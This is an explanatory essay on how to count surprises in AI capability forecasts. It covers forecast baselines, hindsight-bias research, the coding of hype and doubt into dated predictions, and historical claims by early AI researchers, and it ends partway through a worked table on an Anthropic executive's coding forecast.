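# How to count AI capability surprises: observers, baselines and hindsight bias

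## What counts as a surprise

A capability surprise is a gap between what somebody expected artificial intelligence (AI) to be able to do by a certain date and what it could do on that date. AI can do more than expected or less, and people who follow the field disagree about which has been more common. The record of past misses is the natural guide for deciding whether to trust a current AI forecast, move it earlier or move it later, but what one concludes from that record depends heavily on how one counts the misses.

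One example is the reception of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Two weeks later Kahn (2022), in *Is ChatGPT the end of trust?*, called it "shockingly good at mimicking human writing" and reported a professor's verdict that the term paper was finished. Other journalists wrote "breathtaking" and "astounding" in reactions that the blog Planned Obsolescence later collected. Yet machine learning researchers had seen something like this coming, to judge by AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, jokes that the AI revolution surprised everyone except the 352 experts who had been asked about it. One survey question was about AI writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. The median answer for when AI would have an even chance of doing this was seven years, or 2023.

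Both readings are defensible, because journalists and researchers had different information and the researchers had recorded a date. But that date depends on the wording of the question, which AI Impacts asked in two ways. Respondents who had to name a year gave 2023. Those who had to name a probability gave 25% within ten years and reached 50% only at twenty, which is 2036. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) pooled the two wordings and reported 2026. The survey team asked researchers again in the summer of 2022, and Alexander gives their middle answer as 2025. So if an AI first wrote a good school essay in 2023, the date researchers gave was exactly right or two, three or thirteen years too late, depending on which figure is used.

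### The five parts

A complete statement of a capability surprise has five parts: a capability, an observer, the date of the expectation, a baseline and a graded outcome.

The capability is what the system has to do, described precisely enough to check. Writing an essay that earns a high grade and passes a plagiarism detector, for example, is harder than writing one that only has to earn the grade. Vague descriptions lead to disagreements that have little to do with AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They trace much of the apparent disagreement to different definitions and targets, though people who share a definition still disagree considerably. Surprises about sales and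 adoption belong in a separate count. OpenAI employees who bet on how many users ChatGPT would attract in its first week guessed 100,000 at most, according to a passage that Willison (2023) quotes. A million came within five days, which was a surprise about popularity rather than capability.

The observer is the person or group whose expectation one compares with the outcome. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) describes ChatGPT as an overnight sensation that rested on decades of research, and people who had followed that research had less to be surprised by. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that some OpenAI employees, who saw the newest systems every day, thought a chatbot on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, called the technology "not particularly innovative" (Carpenter,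 2023, *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’*). His remark is weak evidence of what he had expected, because he made it in January 2023, after the release, and it concerns the novelty of the method more than what the program could do.

The date of an expectation matters because more information becomes available over time. Researchers asked in 2022, about three months before ChatGPT appeared, missed by more than those asked in 2016, who were looking six years ahead.

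The baseline is the value or rule we compare the outcome with. It can be the observer's recorded forecast, the continuation of a past trend, or an assumption of no change. People who say that progress "surprised everyone" often don't state their baseline, and if they are assuming no change, almost any advance will count as a surprise.

The last element is the graded outcome, and grading takes judgement. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 answers in February 2023 and marked the essay milestone as not yet met, while Alexander dates it to 2023. Both can be right if the milestone was met later that year, but its wording also leaves room for disagreement. Kahn describes a test by Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who gave five ChatGPT essays to a program for spotting machine-written text, which flagged all five with 99.9% confidence. ChatGPT fails the milestone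 if that program counts as a plagiarism detector, but may pass if the term covers only software that looks for copied passages.

A surprise is upward if the capability arrived earlier or was stronger than the observer expected, which means the observer underestimated it. A surprise is downward if the observer overestimated the capability and it arrived later or was weaker than expected.

An invented example shows how much each part of the comparison affects what counts as a surprise. A written translation exam has a maximum of 100 points. At the start of 2024, the best AI system scores 40, and a panel of forecasters expects 60 by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, the best system scores 70. Each row after the first changes one part of the comparison.

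| What changes | Expected | Actual | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the panel's forecast from early 2024 | 60 | 70 | Upward, 10 points |
| Capability: live spoken interpreting, same panel | 50 | 35 | Downward, 15 points |
| Observer: the developer's own engineers | 80 | 70 | Downward, 10 points |
| Date: the same panel in mid-2025, after a system scored 66 | 75 | 70 | Downward, 5 points |
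| Baseline: the past trend of 20 points a year continues | 80 | 70 | Downward, 10 points |
| Grading: only the system's first attempt counts | 60 | 55 | Downward, 5 points |

The AI systems are the same in every row. Someone could argue that people underestimate AI by citing the first row, or make the case look stronger by using no change as the baseline and claiming 30 points. Five rows support the opposite conclusion, and neither argument requires misstating a number.

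### The vocabulary of forecasting

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions across many academic and professional subjects. Blind guessing earns about 25%, and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, scored 44% when the benchmark appeared in September 2020, according to Planned Obsolescence. A milestone is a described achievement, like the school essay, that a system either has or hasn't reached. Forecast errors are usually measured in points for benchmarks and in years for milestones.

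A point forecast gives a single value, such as 57% on MMLU or an essay in 2023. A probability forecast assigns chances to the possible outcomes. The 2016 researchers gave probability forecasts, and their median answers for the essay were a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2023 and 90% by 2031. Together, these answers imply an 80% chance that the essay would arrive between 2018 and 2031, and a 20% chance that it would fall outside that period. Shortening the forecast to "2023" makes it sound like a claim about one particular year.

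A forecaster's median is the value or date that they think the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. A group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. The year 2023 is a median in both senses, since it is the middle one of the respondents' individual median dates. If forecasters judge their medians well, about half of their milestones should arrive before the median date and half after it, so early arrivals are to be expected.

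Resolving a forecast means deciding, under stated rules, what happened and therefore how the forecast turned out. The rules can be hard to apply. AI Impacts asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't observe that directly, so Levermore looked for public demonstrations, with a year's allowance, and concedes that his count of achievements is probably too low as a result. Resolved forecasts are also scarce, at least for the larger questions. Sarma and colleagues list their absence among the main weaknesses of forecasting about general AI.

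Planned Obsolescence observes that machine learning researchers rarely record predictions unprompted, so many of the usable predictions come from surveys and contests. In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. A forecasting platform works in much the same way but has no closing date. On Metaculus, one of the best known, anyone can sign up and predict the answers to a long list of questions. The site awards or deducts points as each question resolves, and it publishes a combined forecast that gives more weight to users with better records.

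The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the word "superforecaster" for a person with an unusually accurate record in past forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters need not be experts in the subject they forecast, so they are a different kind of observer from AI researchers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from both groups.

### Surprise and error

A surprising outcome does not by itself show that the forecaster was wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI will pass some exam by the end of the year, and one does. That is mildly surprising, but if the forecaster gives many events a 20% chance, about one in five of them should happen. If none did, the forecasts would be too high.

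Evidence that a forecaster was wrong has to come from a run of unlikely outcomes or from one that the forecaster had almost ruled out. Out of ten unrelated events at 20% each, two should happen on average. Five or more would happen only about 3% of the time, so a forecaster who saw five should suspect that the 20% was too low. An example of the second kind comes from a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. Its superforecasters expected the best score on MMLU to reach 57% by June 2022. It reached 68%, a result that Planned Obsolescence reports they had rated incredibly unlikely. The 11-point miss was evidence that their range was too narrow or too low, though for someone with a wide range it could have been ordinary bad luck.

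Levermore scored the 2016 survey and estimated, from a rough reading of the researchers' answers, that 24 of its 32 milestones had less than an even chance of happening by early 2023. By his grading, six of the 24 had happened, and a journalist could report each of the six as something the experts thought unlikely. But his estimates for the 24 (four at about 5%, fourteen at 15% and six at 30%) add up to 4.1, so about four should have happened even if the researchers' probabilities were sound. If the milestones were independent, the standard deviation would be about 1.8, and six would be unremarkable. One language model can meet several milestones at once, which makes the spread wider and six even weaker evidence that the probabilities were wrong.

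The other eight milestones had even odds or better. Levermore's estimates for those add up to a little over five achievements, and four had happened. Over all 32 milestones, the researchers' answers implied about nine achievements, and he counted ten. The total was close to what they expected, but several individual outcomes on either side of even odds were not.

A correct forecast date doesn't prove that the forecaster understood the problem, either. Alexander suspects that many respondents give whatever distance sounds reasonable for a hard but solvable problem, regardless of the year they are asked. If that distance is six years, people will name 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the problem is solved in 2023, the first group will seem to have seen it coming and the second will look foolish, even though both used the same rule and knew equally little.

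### The order of work

Anyone counting capability surprises should start from expectations that people wrote down, because those who know an outcome tend to remember it as more predictable than it was. Each expectation needs a date and wording definite enough to be proved wrong. The counter should choose the observer and baseline before grading, since a person who already knows the score of 70 can pick whichever row of the table suits the argument. The counter then grades the outcome under stated rules and measures the direction and size of the miss, and how improbable the forecaster had thought it. Finally, the counter should check which forecasts survive, which were graded, and which have dates still in the future. For example, a tally from early 2023 could record a milestone with a median date of 2026 as early but not yet as late.

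## Why memory cannot supply the count

People who are asked later whether an AI system surprised them already know how things turned out, and that knowledge changes what they think they expected. Usually they remember the outcome as more predictable than it was, which is hindsight bias. After a great shock, they may make the opposite error and say that nobody could have known. No single adjustment can correct for both errors, because the first makes the count of AI surprises too low and the second makes it too high.

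### Judging the past with the answer in hand

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between British and Gurkha forces that began in Nepal in 1814. They then estimated how likely each of four endings had been, judging from the passage. One group didn't learn the ending. Each of the other four groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one, so three of those groups received a false report. English-speaking students gave these average estimates for the Gurkha war:

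| Ending | Students who saw no ending | Students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who believed an ending had happened gave it a higher probability than other students did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

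The ending students had read also affected how they judged the evidence. They rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-speaking class, students who had read of a British victory rated it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 for those who had read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 for those who saw no ending. Someone who looks back from ChatGPT and picks out the papers that "clearly" pointed to it may likewise be giving those papers more weight because they know the outcome.

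A higher estimate after the fact isn't always a mistake, because the outcome is also evidence. ChatGPT showed that predicting text could take a program further than many people had thought, so someone today may reasonably conclude that a machine-written school essay was always likely by 2023. But it is wrong to assume that people in 2016 thought so, or that they should have.

Fischhoff tested for that mistake. He told new students the endings but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing them. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high on average. He asked others to guess what students who didn't know the ending had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was reliably smaller than the original 10.8. The guesses about other students matter most for AI, because many claims about surprise concern what "the experts" or "everyone"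 expected.

### Misremembering one's own forecast

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) compared remembered forecasts with written ones. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students in Israel gave a probability for each of fifteen possible results per trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. Two weeks to several months later, the students had to write down the same probabilities again, with no warning that their memory would be tested. If they couldn't remember a figure, they were to give the one they would have chosen at the time. The experimenters then asked which events the students believed had happened.

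For events they thought had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had written. The share was 67% among students asked to remember after two weeks and 84% among those asked after three to six months, although that difference could just barely be due to chance. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities, which is close to an even split.

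Judged by their written forecasts, the students had met some real surprises. They believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened, and 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. They had met almost no such big surprises if judged by the forecasts they remembered, because they remembered giving very few of the events that happened a probability below 30%.

The lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers show how this could affect a count. According to those lines, a student who had given an event a 20% chance later remembered giving it about 61% if they thought it had happened and about 20% if they thought it hadn't. For an event given an 80% chance, the remembered figures were about 84% and 57%. The lines are rough, especially at low probabilities, where few events took place, and they weren't fitted to AI forecasts. But suppose they applied to two people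 who each made forecasts for ten AI milestones, and AI systems then reached five of the ten.

| Probability written for each milestone | Expected number, from the record | Expected number, from memory | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | about 4 | 5 |
| 80% | 8 | about 7 | 5 |

In their written forecasts, one forecaster underestimated AI by three milestones and the other overestimated it by three. When they recall those forecasts from memory, the underestimate shrinks to about one milestone and the overestimate to about two. Ordinary hindsight bias therefore makes both kinds of surprise look smaller, but it shrinks underestimates more, so a count based on recollection will be skewed towards cases where people expected too much of AI.

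Hindsight bias also removes a forecaster's reason to change. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers saying 50% will see little wrong with how they forecast. As Fischhoff and Beyth point out, that person may resolve to prepare for the next event they consider 50% likely, then be surprised again by one they gave a 30% chance.

### What people mean by "I knew it"

The review *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three levels. Memory distortion is a false recollection of one's earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"), inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"), and foreseeability is a belief about one's own ability to predict ("I knew it would happen"). Roese and Vohs cite experiments in which the levels did not vary together, but they call the evidence sparse.

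The division is useful for an AI count because only memory distortion concerns what a person forecast. A researcher who wrote 2036 for the school essay and now recalls writing 2023 has misremembered, and the survey form can show it. Someone who says that more text and more computing power were bound to produce ChatGPT may still remember doubting it at the time. Even sincere remarks that a system was inevitable or obvious therefore can't replace a forecast.

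Roese and Vohs also report that hindsight bias grows when people have a simple causal story for what happened. The simple story for ChatGPT is that decades of research led to a larger model, which was then given a convenient chat window. This story may well be right, but it leaves out the approaches that looked as promising in 2016 and led nowhere. Leaving them out makes the successful approach seem easier to have picked.

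### How strong the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The two effects are about the same size, though measured on different scales. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time. With no effect, this would happen 50% of the time.

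The effect on AI milestones, which are real events, may well be weaker than that average. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories.

One researcher's recollection may be accurate, but people's errors lean the same way, so interviewing more people doesn't cancel them out. Interviewing better-informed people may not help either. The 1991 analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but Roese and Vohs note that Guilbault and colleagues, who defined "expert" more strictly, found no relation.

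Attempts to replicate the original 1975 paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the version in which people try to ignore what they know. One of the failures is a 2025 study, which concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. But Ermark and Fiedler's *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reproduced both the memory effect and the difference between informed and uninformed groups in a single experiment. Given the two large reviews, the bias seems real, but its size varies with the task, so 10.8 points is not a constant that can be subtracted from people's recollections.

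### When nobody saw it coming

ChatGPT startled many people, and a startling outcome may affect memory differently from an expected one. *I could never have expected it to happen* (Mazursky and Ofir, 1990) reports three experiments in which people who had met an unexpected outcome seemed to remember having expected it less than they really had, which is the opposite of ordinary hindsight bias.

Mark and Mellor (1994) disputed this in *we don′t expect it happened*. The participants had rated the quality of a product, whereas earlier work on hindsight used the likelihood of an event. An ordinary product looks worse next to an excellent one, so the low ratings could come from contrast rather than an error of memory. Mazursky and Ofir defended their reading and then ran three more experiments, published in *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?* (Ofir and Mazursky,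 1997). These gave a more qualified result, with the usual bias after mild or moderate surprise and a reversal after strong surprise.

Fischhoff's figures seem to conflict with this, because the less likely an ending had looked, the more people multiplied its odds after being told it had happened. Pezzo (2003) offers a way to reconcile the two in *Surprise, defence, or making sense*. An unexpected outcome makes people look for an explanation. If they find one, the outcome comes to seem predictable and the bias grows. If they don't, they stay surprised, and the bias may shrink or reverse. Pezzo reports that four experiments support this account. Fischhoff's students had a dozen facts they could use to explain any ending, which may be why even the unlikely ones came to seem natural.

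If Pezzo is right, the date of an interview can affect the answer. In December 2022, few members of the public could have explained how a program wrote passable essays, and "nobody saw this coming" was easy to believe. Articles about language models have since explained it, and the same people may now find ChatGPT unsurprising. Anyone who uses recollections to count surprises should record when each one was given.

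People may also infer what they had predicted from how surprised they felt. *The role of surprise in hindsight bias* (Müller and Stahlberg, 2007) describes a model in which a person uses the feeling of surprise to judge how far the prediction was from the outcome. This could mislead people about AI, because several things can amaze them at once. Someone who remembers being astonished by ChatGPT may have been astonished that it was free, or that a million people signed up within days, and may wrongly infer that they had thought the writing itself impossible.

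Self-interest can also distort what people say they expected. Roese and Vohs suggest that people tend to say "I never could have seen it coming" about setbacks in matters they controlled, and "I just knew it" about events they merely watched. Pezzo's results also suggest that people may give the defensive answer only if they feel responsible. A university that had no policy on machine-written essays in 2022 has a reason to say that nobody could have known, so asking it would inflate the upward surprise. A newspaper columnist loses nothing by claiming that it was obvious, which would hide the surprise. The AI Impacts survey avoids both problems because its respondents gave their dates in 2016.

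### Hits, misses and non-events

Hindsight bias changes the probability that people remember giving to an outcome. Selective recall affects which forecasts they remember at all, so it can distort a count even if they remember each of those forecasts accurately.

The arrival of a capability comes with a date, a demonstration and press coverage, and it reminds people of what they used to think, but when a capability fails to arrive, usually nothing happens. The students' memories shifted less for events that had not occurred, and Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that one reason may be that the students hardly noticed the non-occurrence. Experiments on memory are consistent with this. In one that Roese and Vohs describe, people learned that a company's shares had gone up or down, and they then thought mostly of things that fitted the result they had heard.

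In an AI count, this inflates the share of upward surprises. If ten of twenty expectations came true early and ten failed to come true on time, someone who recalls eight of the early arrivals and three of the failures will report that AI beat expectations in 73% of cases (eight of eleven). The true share is 50%. Expectations without a date make this worse, since "AI will one day write a good essay" can be counted as a success once it happens but never as a failure.

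Famous promises are an exception. If a company publicly announces a date, journalists will check back on that date, and a failure will become news. Fischhoff and Beyth had a case of this in their data. Observers noted Nixon's trips more for what did not come of them than for what did, and in one class about 60% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities to things that hadn't happened than they actually had. The experimenters offered the missing results as a possible explanation but didn't test it. If the same thing happens with AI, people will remember a broken promise after forgetting many quiet delays, and may remember believing the promise more than they did. Downward surprises will then seem more common, or larger, than they were.

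The people who made the promise may remember it differently. Nir and Far's *Hindsight Bias* cites a survey of 705 founders of failed start-ups. Before the failure, 77.3% believed their company would succeed, but afterwards only 58% said they had believed it. These figures are second-hand and concern business rather than technology, but they are a reason not to ask an AI company's founders how confident they used to be.

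### The AI effect

Once a machine can do a task, observers often stop treating the task as a sign of intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. Chess is the usual example. Many people saw strong chess as a sign of real thought until IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. After that, people commonly said the machine had merely calculated.

Whether this is a failure of memory depends on what the person says. Suppose a critic wrote in 1990 that only an intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion, and says in 1998 that chess doesn't take intelligence. If she adds that she used to think otherwise, her memory is fine. She has changed her definition of intelligence, perhaps for a good reason, since Deep Blue showed how far fast search could go. If she says that she never believed chess took intelligence, her 1990 article shows that she is wrong.

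People usually describe the AI effect as a claim about definitions, but it may also lead to false memories. Fischhoff's students judged the same military facts differently depending on the ending they had read, and those who tried to ignore the ending largely failed. The critic could similarly revise her idea of intelligence and sincerely believe she had always held the new one.

A count can avoid the problem if each item names a task. "A computer beats the world chess champion by 2000" came true in 1997, whether or not people still think chess requires intelligence. "Machine intelligence by 2000" is a much worse item. If observers stop counting each task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, the prediction never comes true, and a forecaster who had chess in mind is recorded as too optimistic. The AI effect can therefore turn an upward surprise into a downward one, even if everyone's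 memory is perfect.

### Written forecasts and blind judges

A forecast written down beforehand removes memory from the comparison only if the counter looks it up. Fischhoff and Beyth's students had written down their forecasts and still misremembered them. The experimenters also asked other students, who had written nothing, what they would have predicted before the trips. Their answers showed a similar bias, so writing a forecast down gave little protection by itself. The record should include the exact wording and the reasons as well as the probability, because people's views of what mattered change along with the probabilities they remember.

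Where no record exists, someone counting surprises can ask people to explain how things might have turned out otherwise. In a study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians learned the correct diagnosis of a case, and some of them had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true. Hindsight bias fell in that group but did not disappear. Roese and Vohs call the technique consistently effective, but recommend stopping at two or three alternatives, since people who struggle to think of more may decide that the actual outcome was inevitable. Guilbault and colleagues, who pooled attempts to reduce the bias, found that it was no smaller in studies that included such attempts than in the rest. Both could be right if this technique works and others don't, but that possibility is a weak reason to trust a count based on memories corrected in this way.

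Even when the original forecasts survive, someone counting surprises may want to know whether a forecast was reasonable given the evidence at the time. The people judging this should not know the outcome, which is difficult to arrange with AI because almost everyone qualified to judge a language model has heard of ChatGPT. Less famous results are easier to disguise. One could remove the name of an obscure benchmark, show the judges its scores up to 2021 and ask what range they would expect for 2022. If their ranges resemble the original forecast and miss the result in the same way, the forecaster probably made sensible use of the scores then available.

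None of the experiments described here concerned AI forecasts, but the same designs would work for them. If the 2016 survey team still has the individual answers, it could ask respondents to recall what year they gave for the school essay and compare their replies with the original forms. Researchers can test a panel of judges in a similar way by showing half of them the 2022 score before they give their range, with instructions to ignore it. The difference between the two halves estimates that panel's hindsight bias on the kind of question it has to judge.

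## Turning hype and doubt into dated predictions

Few people fill in surveys or enter forecasting tournaments, so most of their recorded expectations about AI are in talks, interviews, books and headlines. Much of this material isn't a forecast. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as claims about a system's performance or abilities that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Someone who says that a chatbot understands language may be hyping it, but isn't making a prediction. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2017 that self-driving cars were achievable "right now". That may have been false, but it was a claim about 2017 and set no deadline. A count of surprises can use hype and doubt only after someone has turned them into predictions with a task and a date.

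### How to code a claim

Coding a claim means entering it in a record in a fixed form, so that a stranger could grade it later. The steps are these:

1. Find the original transcript, recording or text, and read enough around the sentence to see what it is about.
2. Record who said it, when, and in exactly which words. If only a paraphrase exists, record it as a paraphrase and name the person who wrote it.
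3. Write down the task as something a person could check.
4. Turn the deadline into a calendar date. "Within ten years", said in 1957, becomes 1967.
5. Copy the speaker's confidence as given, whether that is "70%", "will" or "may". Don't convert words into numbers.
6. Mark the claim as scorable, scorable under stated readings, or unscorable.

A claim is scorable if two people who know the facts would agree on whether it came true. It is scorable under stated readings if its wording allows several definite tests. The coder then writes down all the tests before looking at the outcome and reports a grade for each. A claim is unscorable if its wording allows no test that could come out either way. The coder keeps unscorable claims in the record to show how many there were, but leaves them out of the tally.

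Some statements sound like forecasts but depend on a condition. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) sorted AI predictions by type, with one class for plans, such as the claim that we can build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. If nobody tries, the claim hasn't failed. Another class covers general remarks about the field, such as the claim that AI will need a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also classifies claims before judging them, and tries its method on five well-known cases.

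### What the early optimists said

The belief that AI forecasters always promise too much is based largely on a few quotations from the 1950s and 1960s. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original sources of many early predictions. He found that AI hype probably peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate what some of the famous predictions implied.

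Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser finds it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI by 1980, although the quote alone suggests it. His doubt comes from the surrounding passage, which is about which jobs will be automated. In it, Simon expects people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work that involves rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services. That expectation fits either reading, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even over machines that can do all of them. A coder should record both readings. Simon was wrong on either, but by much more if he meant that machines would match people at everything.

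A quotation in *Life* magazine is a worse case. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

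Minsky's later account can't safely replace the quotation. He recalled believing that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range is from 1981, so hindsight may have shaped the memory. The coder can set aside both the quotation and the recollection because Minsky published a forecast in 1967. The table codes that forecast and four others that Muehlhauser quotes, including one by the mathematician I. J. Good.

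| Claim | Deadline | Confidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | "will" | Scorable; failed |
| Simon, 1957: machines will handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future" | None | "will" | Unscorable |
| Good, 1959: a "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972 to 1989 | A guess, if it happens within a century | Scorable under stated readings of "useful" |
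| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | His death, in 2016 | "may" | Unscorable |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | 1987 to 2002, if a generation is 20 to 35 years | "I am convinced" | Scorable under stated readings; failed on each |

Even an accurate quotation from a founder isn't the view of the field. In the earliest survey Muehlhauser knows of, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50, so the median was between 1992 and 2022. Anyone who treats the *Life* quotation as the field's forecast will record a miss in 1978, at least 14 years before the median forecast. The survey came late in the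 boom, so the same people might have been more hopeful in 1960. Apparently nobody asked them how confident they were.

It is also easy to mistake which task people expected AI to do. In the early 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser's impression is that the excitement was mainly about selling such programs. The collection of published forecasts he examined has only three from 1971 to 1992 that predict human-level AI, and all three extrapolate from trends in computing power. Someone who counts the expert-systems boom as a failed forecast of human-level AI is grading a prediction that hardly anyone published.

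Three groups supplied 46 of the collection's 65 forecasts, or about 70%, so the collection may not be a fair sample of opinion. Five forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, eighteen from a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom one interviewer, Alexander Kruel, questioned in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who assembled the collection worked for an institute with ties to both the futurists and the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that searching other social networks would have found a rather different set.

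Records of predictions can also contain plain mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala concluded from a set of AI predictions that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to an error in how they had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. Muehlhauser's page has a smaller error. It puts 29 forecasts in a fourth group, "other", but the total leaves room for only 19. A second person should recode at least a sample of any record before anyone draws conclusions from it.

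### "Soon" and "never"

A claim that AI will "soon" do something has no deadline, so it can come true but never fail. A single demonstration would refute a claim that AI will "never" do it, but no amount of waiting could confirm it. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, raised the problem of missing deadlines on a panel in 1961. Minsky had said he would bet that a computer of the day could, if properly programmed, read print faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

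When predictions have no dates, how many turn out right depends on when they are checked. In an invented example, ten optimists each name a task they say AI will soon do, and ten sceptics each name a different task they say it will never do. After five years, AI can do two of the optimists' tasks and one of the sceptics'. After fifteen years, it can do six of the optimists' tasks and three of the sceptics'.

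| How the counter treats the claims | Ten "soon" claims | Ten "never" claims |
|---|---|---|
| As spoken, graded after fifteen years | 6 right, 0 wrong, 4 open | 0 right, 3 wrong, 7 open |
| With a five-year limit on each | 2 right, 8 wrong | 9 right, 1 wrong |

If the counter takes the claims as stated, all nine resolved claims were resolved in the optimists' favor, with three upward surprises and no downward ones. With a five-year limit, the count is one upward surprise and eight downward ones.

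A counter who gives up on "soon" after two years but treats "never" as right so far makes the opposite mistake, and will find the optimists wrong most of the time and the sceptics almost always right. It is probably fairest to grade "soon" under several limits, such as three, five and ten years, and to grade "never" over the same periods. If the balance of surprises reverses between the three-year and ten-year limits, the counter should report the reversal rather than pick one limit.

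Some reported uses of "never" have the same problem as the *Life* quotation. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport writes that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told him large language models would never be able to deliver what companies had promised for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The "never" is in Newport's paraphrase. The words he quotes directly, "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools", are a complaint about present products. The claim can't be scored until somebody asks Marcus for his wording and lists the promises.

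Many doubters make no dated prediction that could be coded. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, suspects a publication bias in technology forecasts because pessimists may ignore the question if they think a technology impossible or irrelevant, or may be reluctant to give a timescale that they find very uncertain. Early AI seems to fit this pattern, since Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of the field's early publications contain nothing about how fast it would advance. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", but gave no date.

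Suppose 20 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within ten years and say so in print, while the other 80 expect it to take at least fifty and keep quiet. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, the published record will contain 20 forecasts, all of them overestimates, although most of the field was right not to expect it by then. The pessimists' silence therefore inflates the count of downward surprises. Taking undated claims literally inflates the count of upward surprises, and there is no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

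### A worked case: 90% of the code

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Fortune (2025) reported that he predicted AI would write "90% of all the code produced" within three to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), is less definite about whose code he meant. Amodei said that "we are not far from the world" where AI is writing "90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months".

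| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker and date | Dario Amodei, March 10, 2025 |
| Task, narrow reading | AI writes 90% of the code at Anthropic |
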